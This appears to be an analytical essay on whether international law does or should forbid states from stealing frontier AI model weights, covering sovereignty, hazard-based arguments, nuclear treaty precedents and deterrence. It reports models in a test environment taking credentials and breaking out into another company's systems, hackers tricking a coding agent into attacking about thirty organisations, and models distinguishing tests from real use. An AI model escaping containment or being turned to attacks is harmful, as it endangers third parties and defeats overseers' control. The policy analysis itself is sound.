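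Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, argues that the strict rule is already the law. Under the general rule of sovereignty, a violation has never required damage, since a foreign aircraft violates a country's airspace just by flying through it. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in 2023, American officials called its presence "a clear violation of our sovereignty, as well as international law" without alleging any harm. Terry argues that anyone who wants a looser rule for cyber espionage has to prove that states created one, and that too many states reject such a rule for anyone to prove this.

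The balloon proves less than Terry thinks. States have long agreed that foreign aircraft need permission to enter their airspace, but they have made no comparable agreement about networks. Governments do not treat satellite photography of the same bases as a violation of their territory. What counts as an intrusion seems to depend on what states have accepted in each setting, and they have accepted a great deal of intrusion into networks. Ney took their public silence about countless known intrusions as evidence against a general prohibition.

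Terry and Kurosaki both give weight to the position of the African Union's 55 members, which was carefully considered. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, by the jurist who drafted the position, describes how intelligence officers took part throughout. Editors of the Tallinn Manual helped train the African officials, who went on to reject the Manual's threshold. But customary law depends especially on the states that an issue affects most. Terry counts the African states among them because they are vulnerable to cyber espionage, whereas the drafter writes that they are neither the principal targets of hostile operations nor the leading operators.

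France is a leading cyber operator, and its conduct does not match its own position on sovereignty. Kenny describes how French police in 2020 sent a malicious update to more than 60,000 phones on an encrypted network called EncroChat, in at least 120 countries, and copied data from them. The police appear to have had no consent from those countries, so under the French position the operation would have violated the sovereignty of each one.

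Kurosaki has a reasonable answer to such cases. Following the International Court of Justice, he argues that a state weakens a rule when it claims a right to break it, but does not destroy the rule just by breaking it. China denied stealing the personnel files and Russia denied the SolarWinds break-in, so neither claimed that such intrusions were lawful. But this answer creates a problem for his own prediction that custom is moving towards the strict rule. Ney did claim that espionage is lawful, speaking for the United States, one of the most capable spying powers, and Braverman, speaking for Britain, called information-gathering legitimate. More governments now say that unauthorised access is unlawful, but it is hard to see how their view becomes general custom while these two states openly maintain the opposite.

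### Whether an export control implies a legal claim

Kurosaki thinks Washington has already implied that stealing weights is wrongful. His evidence includes the Biden administration's export controls on weights, the June 2026 executive order and the Pax Silica declaration. He accepts that domestic legislation is not in itself evidence of what states believe international law requires, but he thinks the reasons governments give for it may become such evidence.

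Export controls do not show that international law forbids foreign spies to steal what they cover. An export rule restricts what people may send abroad and imposes no duty on a foreign intelligence service. Governments also classify documents and imprison people who leak them, but nobody infers that foreign spies break international law by reading them. In its 2013 strategy, the Obama administration described trade secret theft as a threat to national security but, as Fidler observed, did not claim that it violated international law.

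Kurosaki also suggests, more modestly, that export controls on weights are evidence that losing them is more than trivial harm, which some scholars think an intrusion must cause to violate sovereignty. An official designation would then have some legal effect, because it could make a harm look more serious, but only among states that already count the loss of a secret as harm. Visek asked whether it should matter that the victim had designated a system as "critical infrastructure", and left the question open. Japan has said that attacks on such infrastructure may violate sovereignty, but it was referring to physical damage and loss of function.

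### Who would pay for a stricter rule

*Sovereignty in Cyberspace* attributed some states' hesitation to accept the rule to their valuing freedom to operate abroad more than protection from hostile operations. Kenny shows that agencies that keep a constant presence in foreign networks to gather intelligence would be in permanent violation of the strict rule. Under that rule, if the NSA used Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks and then broke into them, China would have a legal grievance and could claim a right to take countermeasures.

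In exchange, American labs would gain a rule that their most likely attackers already say they support. China has promoted "cyber sovereignty" since at least 2015, the year Americans learned of the theft of the personnel files. The United States might also obey the rule more carefully than its rivals, because Pentagon lawyers review military cyber operations against international law before they go ahead. At present the strict rule would probably restrict American intelligence more than it protected American labs. Kurosaki expects the balance to change if Chinese capabilities catch up, and he is right that a country with more worth stealing has more reason to want a rule. But the rule would still have to change what thieves do, and the French and Chinese records give little reason to expect that.

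Kenny recommends a threshold between the French and British positions. The United States could propose a narrow threshold that treats copying a frontier model's weights as a serious harm in itself and leaves the rules for other espionage unchanged. It would then have to stop its own agencies from copying foreign labs' weights, a small sacrifice while Chinese developers publish so many of theirs. It would also need a reason for protecting weights that does not apply equally to weapons designs, which states have long spied on.

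## Condemning theft because the model is dangerous

A government that wants to outlaw the theft of model weights, but not espionage in general, has to explain why weights deserve more protection than radar designs or personnel files. One answer is that some models are dangerous to everybody. On this hazard-based framing, stealing such a model is wrong because of the danger it creates for third parties, whoever owns the model and whoever takes it. The victim's government could then call its lab a national security asset without weakening its complaint. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

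1. Some frontier models can help people cause mass harm, for example by shutting down power grids or making biological weapons.
2. Theft removes the developer's safeguards and makes it more likely that careless or hostile people will get the model.
3. Much of the harm would fall on people with no part in the rivalry between the thief and the victim.
4. It is wrong to impose such a risk on third parties without a very good reason.
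5. Therefore, it is wrong to steal such a model, whatever the thief's purpose and the owner's status.

The conclusion is slightly too strong, because the fourth premise allows an exception for a very good reason. A state that copied a model to stop an imminent attack might have such a reason. The premises support a strong presumption against theft, which ordinary reasons of state, such as keeping up with a rival, would not overcome.

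### How dangerous the models are

The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic held Mythos back from general release because it thought the model could be dangerous in the wrong hands. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that a preview version had, on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. When the US government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

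Decisions this costly are better evidence of danger than a press release. Still, Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some of the labs' warnings are partly marketing, since the labs need enormous investment and want to appear ahead. Government testers have less reason to exaggerate. In July, British and American institutes published results from tests in which models attacked a simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. With their safeguards off, the strongest closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) completed the attack in six or seven out of ten attempts.

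That network was weakly defended, and the AI-assisted attacks seen so far have relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched software. A stolen model would therefore do most damage to organisations with poor security. These include many operators of power and water systems, which may go years without installing a fix because they cannot interrupt service.

The biological evidence is less direct. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This doesn't establish that the models would help, but a pandemic could kill so many people that even a small chance of causing one matters. The tests may also miss dangerous abilities, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

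The second premise depends on how much protection the safeguards provide. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The hackers had to trick it into believing that it was testing defences, and they had to work where Anthropic could see them. These safeguards were far from perfect, since the trick worked and a few of the intrusions succeeded, but with stolen weights the hackers could have retrained the model to obey, and no one at Anthropic would have noticed the attack.

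The campaign also illustrates the third premise. Its targets were technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and none of them had a say in how Anthropic protected its model.

### Threats to humanity and threats to the nation

People who call a model dangerous may mean that it threatens humanity or that it threatens their country, and the two meanings can lead to opposite policies. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in 2023, wrote his dissertation on this difference. According to the abstract in *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, he asked why states so often fail to act against dangers that could destroy everyone.

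Sears built on securitization theory, which calls the thing said to be in danger the referent object. If that object is humanity, the threat is the technology itself, and states can protect themselves by restraining one another. If it is the nation, the threat is a rival who might get the technology first, and the obvious protection is to get ahead. Sears argued that joint action fails when the great powers fear each other more than the shared danger. Three conditions influence which fear is stronger: how stable the balance of power is, how much domestic influence advocates of each view have, and what political leaders believe about the threat.

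One of his three cases is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In March 1946 a committee led by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. National governments could keep only the safer activities. The plan applied to the United States too, because the committee thought bomb material was too dangerous for any country to produce alone.

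In June, Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations. It added punishments that no great power could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

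All three of Sears's conditions were unfavourable. The United States had a monopoly that nobody expected to last, so the balance of power was about to change. The scientists who wanted international control had less influence in Washington than the officers and members of Congress who wanted to keep the secret. Among the leaders, Harry Truman was "only half persuaded" and Stalin seems never to have considered international control, according to *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). Espionage probably made things worse, because Soviet spies had already obtained the design of the bomb, which made an American offer to share atomic knowledge worth less to Stalin.

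*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* also uses the atomic negotiations as a case but offers a different explanation. It argues that appeals to humanity end up challenging state sovereignty, and policymakers respond by coming to see the danger as something humanity can live with indefinitely. If that is right, better arguments would not have saved the 1946 plan. A rule against stealing weights may have better prospects, since states would have to give up one kind of spying rather than their mines and factories.

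Critics have used Sears's distinction against Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essays in Situational Awareness urged the United States to protect its labs from spies. Aschenbrenner wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". The essays mention national security 31 times and humanity six times. He worried most that an adversary would steal the weights of a model that could automate AI research, just before such models began improving very rapidly. In Sears's terms, he saw the thief as the main threat, whereas someone concerned with humanity would worry first about the rapid improvement. The critics fear that a government persuaded by Aschenbrenner would race, as would its rivals, and that an agreement to slow down would become as hard to reach as the one on atomic energy.

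Aschenbrenner offered a reasonable reply, arguing that the United States would have time to make very advanced AI safe if its lead were one or two years, but not if it were one or two months. Theft would then endanger everyone by forcing the leader to hurry. This is a hazard-based argument for security, but it works only if the leader would use the extra time for safety. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China might find it hard to stop and wait.

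The contrast between the two framings can also be overstated. Lewis-Jones (2025) observes in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that they are often intertwined, since a state that ignores dangers to humanity also fails to secure its own survival. Three cases are also too few to show that framing decides the outcome. The atomic plan might have failed however its supporters framed it, because Stalin wanted a bomb.

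In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) worry about the opposite mistake. They point out that somebody has to decide what humanity needs and that powerful states are best placed to do so, which could result in "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". If the US government condemned the theft of a model as dangerous only when the model was American, its complaint would fit that description.

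### What existing rules about dangerous things protect

States have already agreed to rules that protect some things because of the harm they could do. Three of these rules resemble what a hazard-based rule for models would need.

| Rule | What it covers | What states must do | Effect on espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, article 56 (1977) | Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations in wartime | Not attack them if severe civilian losses could follow, with narrow exceptions | None |
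| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (1980, amended 2005) | Civilian nuclear material and facilities | Guard them, punish thieves and help to recover stolen material | No limit on gathering information |
| UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials | Keep them from terrorists and other non-state actors | None |

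Article 56 protects dams and nuclear power stations "even where these objects are military objectives", which is the feature the hazard-based argument most needs. Even if an army wants to cut off its enemy's electricity and the power station is a legitimate target in every other respect, the danger to civilians still counts against attacking it. The protection ends only if the station gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support. Similarly, a lab's importance to its country's security would not invalidate a complaint about theft that is based on the model's danger.

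But article 56 concerns acts of violence, and copying the plans of a dam is not one. A commander may need spies to find out where the dam's electricity goes and so whether the exception applies. The United States has also never ratified the protocol, although China has joined it.

The nuclear material convention requires states to treat the theft of nuclear material as a serious crime, whatever the thief's motive, and to prosecute or extradite the people responsible. It originally required states to guard material during international shipment, and the 2005 amendment, in force since 2016, extended that duty to domestic use and storage. However, the treaty is aimed at criminals. It excludes material held for military purposes, and the amended text also excludes much of what armed forces do in their official duties.

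It also relies on the stolen thing being a physical object, which model weights are not. Stolen plutonium leaves the inventory short, and the police can recover it, but neither is true of a copied file.

Resolution 1540 binds every member of the United Nations. It forbids states to help non-state actors obtain weapons of mass destruction, and it requires states to secure related materials and control exports. A foreign intelligence service acts under a state's authority, so the prohibition does not cover its thefts. But the resolution's definition of related materials includes technology on national control lists that could be used to design such weapons. If a government put a model capable of designing pathogens on its list, it could argue that every state holding a copy had a duty to guard it, including one that had stolen it. That reading is untested, and under it careless storage would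 be a clearer violation than the theft.

None of these rules is known to have stopped a state from spying. In 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took Iran's archive of research on nuclear weapons. Israel's prime minister displayed the files on television, and the American secretary of state vouched for them. Few secrets are more dangerous than bomb designs, yet Israel's allies saw the theft as a service to everyone else. The treaties are useful precedents for protecting things because they are dangerous and for making their owners guard them, but a rule that restrained intelligence services would be new.

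### If similar models are free to download

Stealing a model adds little danger if anyone can download a similar one, and Chinese open-weight models are not far behind the leading American ones. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, 周 (2026) describes the gap as still closing. He reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking, and that a Chinese open-weight model beat Mythos 5 on a test of reasoning about software flaws.

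Models with similar general ability can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious result, making the target run any code the attacker chooses, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. On the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

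In July, stealing a leading American model would have given criminals abilities they could not get from models they could download. The advantage would have lasted only a few months, but software companies need that time to repair the flaws that new models find, and a thief could attack before the repairs were ready. Because the advantage is temporary, a hazard-based rule should cover a model only while it is clearly more dangerous than freely available models, whereas protection based on ownership would last much longer.

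The comparison with open weights also creates a problem for the victim's government. A developer that publishes a dangerous model gives it to every terrorist and criminal, which is worse than losing it to one thief. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the AI company founder Alexandr Wang reach this conclusion in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models that are as good as expert virologists. Washington defends open-weight models in general and objects to covert copying. If it condemned theft because the stolen model was dangerous, it would have to accept that some models are too dangerous for their own developers to publish.

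### A thief who guards the copy

A foreign intelligence service may protect a stolen model better than the lab did. It has no customers to serve, it can keep the model on offline computers, and it can imprison an employee who leaks it. If the copy never gets out and nobody uses it to attack anyone, third parties suffer no harm.

They do face more risk, because every additional copy is another chance for something to go wrong. If a lab has a 2 percent chance of losing control of its model in a given year, and a foreign service that is just as careful takes a copy, the chance that at least one of them loses control rises to almost 4 percent. A much more careful thief would add less risk. If the lab's own security is poor, the extra risk from a disciplined intelligence service might be small compared with the existing risk.

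States have overestimated how carefully they guard dangerous tools before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that came from the NSA, even though the agency was among the most secretive organisations in the world and had strong reasons to protect them. North Korean hackers used one of the tools in WannaCry, a malicious program that spread to computers in about 150 countries. It forced British hospitals to cancel appointments, harming people who had no part in the dispute between the NSA and whoever robbed it.

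A lab also creates another copy when it shares its weights with an allied government or stores them in a data centre abroad. If creating another copy is wrong, these arrangements are wrong too. They differ from theft because the lab can set conditions and inspectors can check whether the new holder meets them. An intelligence service that denies having the model cannot let anyone inspect how the model is stored. The objection to a careful thief is therefore mainly that outsiders cannot check whether the thief is careful.

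A well-guarded copy can also be harmful, depending on how its holder uses it. An army could keep a stolen model perfectly secure and use it to break into another country's water systems. But the harm comes from the attack and would be the same if the army had built the model itself. If American agencies attacked foreign networks with a legally obtained model, the people who depended on those networks would be no better off.

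### Spying to find out what a rival is building

Some spying on AI labs may make everyone safer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare to the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. If a state seems about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, or to lose control of what it is building, its rivals will sabotage the project to prevent it. Since every state knows this, none can expect to win by racing.

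This kind of deterrence needs good information. A government that knows a rival's data centre is only running chatbots has no reason to attack it, but one that has to guess may assume the worst. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore lists espionage among the things that stabilise the standoff. It would be odd to condemn espionage on the grounds that AI is dangerous if the espionage helps prevent a war.

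The paper ranks hostile acts by severity and usefully separates spying from theft. Spying on a developer's messages, phones and buildings is in the mildest category. Stealing model weights is in the next category up, along with secretly damaging a rival's training runs. A state can usually learn what a rival is building without taking it. For example, a spy who reads a lab's internal test results learns what the model can do without giving anyone else that ability.

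A hazard-based rule could therefore forbid copying weights and leave other spying alone. A suspicious government would lose some reassurance, because it may not believe documents that a rival could have faked, whereas running the model itself would resolve its doubts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest inspections in which an AI system checks a facility and reports only whether it is following the agreed limits, so that no secrets leave the building. They call this speculative. Joint testing of finished models would be easier to arrange but would reveal little about models still in training.

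The authors would probably not support a complete ban on stealing weights. They think it implausible that labs could keep out the most capable states. Trying would take years and drive away researchers, since more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. It could also convince China that the United States was seeking a monopoly, which might provoke sabotage. They recommend enough security to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, and accept that several responsible states will have powerful models. They consider theft by a rival superpower worrying but tolerable, and see a leak to everyone as the real disaster.

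Their position depends on the rival keeping its copy from leaking, which the NSA failed to do with its hacking tools. It also assumes that states will interpret each other's thefts correctly. If the victim sees the theft of its weights as sabotage and the thief sees it as routine intelligence work, the victim may retaliate in a way the thief did not expect. An agreement not to steal weights would remove that misunderstanding.

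### What the owner would have to accept

A government that condemns the theft of a model because the model is dangerous implies that its own labs must guard such models carefully, which invites questions about whether they do. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is an awkward example. The company was testing several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

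A third party suffered a break-in even though nobody had stolen the model. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment properly. A Chinese diplomat could fairly ask why a theft that might lead to such an accident is an offence against the world, while the accident is a matter for the company. A consistent rule would require labs to contain their models as well as protect them from theft. Most of their safety commitments are currently voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law.

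Somebody would also have to decide which models are dangerous. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), by two researchers at the AI Now Institute, accuses AI companies and safety organisations of using talk of an arms race and human extinction to make that decision themselves. It contrasts them with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed ways of measuring the risks of nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and public institutions should decide whether to accept it. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and AI has no comparable limit.

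Khlaaf and West also reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, because AI is a tool for automating tasks and supporting decisions and is not itself a weapon. That is true of most uses, but less persuasive for a model that can carry out a cyberattack from beginning to end. Their point about who decides whether a model is dangerous is stronger. A lab that declares its model dangerous gains attention and investors, and may gain government protection. Other countries would have good reason to ignore a rule that applied whenever an American company called its model dangerous.

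If the rule also bound the model's owner, it would be more burdensome for the United States and more credible abroad. Labs would have to pay for better security and submit to outside tests. American agencies would have to refrain from stealing foreign models that were dangerous enough. A government unwilling to accept these obligations probably cares more about keeping its lead than about the danger.

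### From danger back to national security

If a government announces that its lab has built a model that can disable a power grid, foreign intelligence services learn that the model is worth stealing, if only to protect their own grids. Warning that a model is dangerous can therefore make the lab a more attractive target, just as calling the lab a national security asset might.

The Cairo Review finds this problem in Anthropic's public arguments. The company argues both that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States and its leading labs should keep a decisive advantage over China. The more persuasive the claim about danger, the stronger the case for keeping the technology from China, and the more reason China has to see American labs as part of a national security project. Chinese officials may then take talk of safety to mean containment.

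The order of June 2026 shows how easily one concern turns into the other. Officials feared what two models could do in the wrong hands, but they restricted access by nationality. An American criminal could have kept his access, while businesses and government users in allied countries lost theirs without warning. A restriction based on danger would have depended on what users wanted the models for and how well they could protect them.

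Governments can show that they are sincere about the danger of a model by letting an outside body assess it. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested in 2026 that the United States use its lead to build an international system for overseeing AI, perhaps with China as a member. He based the idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities in rival states. A finding by such a body that a stolen model was dangerous would be more credible than the same statement from the White House. It would also be harder to obtain, because the United States would have to let foreign experts examine its best models, which would create new opportunities for theft.

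### Whether Beijing could accept the premises

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that accepts much of the argument. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to the essay, criminals used AI to attack water and electricity systems in several cities in 2026, and the attacks were traced to more than one country. 青原 concludes that such risks cross borders and that no state can manage them alone.

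This amounts to the first and third premises. It also supports part of the second, since the author worries that criminals can now use models easily and mentions people who mass-produce fake material with open-source tools. That worry is a reason to oppose a theft that could give criminals a more dangerous model.

The essay does not mention stealing weights, however, and it blames the United States, without naming it, for much of what has gone wrong. It says that "individual countries" have treated too much of AI as a security matter, imposed export controls and formed exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. It calls on states to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. It lists sharing open-source technology among the areas where distrust has held back cooperation, and suggests starting with less sensitive subjects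 such as weather warnings and public health. A rule about American labs' secrets would be a much more sensitive place to start.

How far the essay reflects official policy is also uncertain. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and it does not call for slower development. On 27 November the journal's website republished the passages on danger as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), leaving out the complaints about export controls and exclusive clubs. Perhaps the editors simply chose the first part of a long essay, but they were evidently comfortable with the warning about human survival.

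The diplomatic setting was more favourable than earlier in the year. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's account of the meeting added little detail.

China could probably accept a rule against letting dangerous models reach terrorists and criminals. It voted for Resolution 1540, which has the same purpose, and such a rule would not require it to admit to any theft. It would be more reluctant to accept a ban on states copying weights. American developers have most of the closed models worth stealing, so the ban would restrict China more than the United States, at least until Chinese labs have similar secrets to protect. China accepted the 2015 pledge in a comparable position, but it did so under the threat of sanctions and by most accounts later broke the pledge.

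### A rule in one sentence

A hazard-based rule that takes account of these objections might read as follows:

*No state may copy a model's weights without the holder's consent, or help others to do so, if independent tests show that the model could help people cause mass harm well beyond what freely available models allow, and every state must ensure that anyone holding such weights under its authority, including its own agencies, keeps them secure.*

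Suppose first that a foreign army steals a model that can break into power stations far more reliably than any open-weight model. The victim's president has called the lab a national security asset, and the army wanted the model for defence. The theft doesn't breach the 2015 pledge, because it wasn't meant to benefit a company, but it does breach this rule, regardless of what the president said or why the army wanted the model. The victim has to prove who took the weights and show what independent testers found. It should also act quickly. If a developer publishes an equally capable model six months later, the theft will still have been a breach, but other governments will see little reason to punish a state for having a model as capable as one anyone can download.

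Now suppose the thief takes a translation model that could not help anyone cause mass harm, and gives it to a company at home. The hazard-based rule does not apply, however much the model cost to develop. The victim has to rely on the commercial espionage norm, which covers this theft well. If the army had taken the model for its own interpreters, neither the rule nor the norm would apply, and the victim would have only the usual responses to spying. The hazard-based rule therefore cannot replace the 2015 pledge. Most of what labs sell is probably closer to the translation model than to the dangerous one.

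In the last case, an intelligence service steals the dangerous model, keeps it on isolated computers in a guarded building and uses it only to find flaws in its own country's hospitals and power stations. The service has broken the first half of the rule and kept the second, and it may have prevented more harm than it risked. The rule still condemns the theft because other people cannot check how careful the service is, and they would be harmed by a mistake. The law forbids private citizens to keep plutonium for the same reason, however careful they are. Many governments would find the rule too strict because it forbids intelligence work they regard as defensive.

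A weaker rule could drop the ban on copying and keep only the duty to guard the weights. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could accept it, and Beijing might too. It would reduce the chance of a catastrophic leak, but it would give a lab no grounds for complaint if a foreign intelligence service copied its model and stored it securely.
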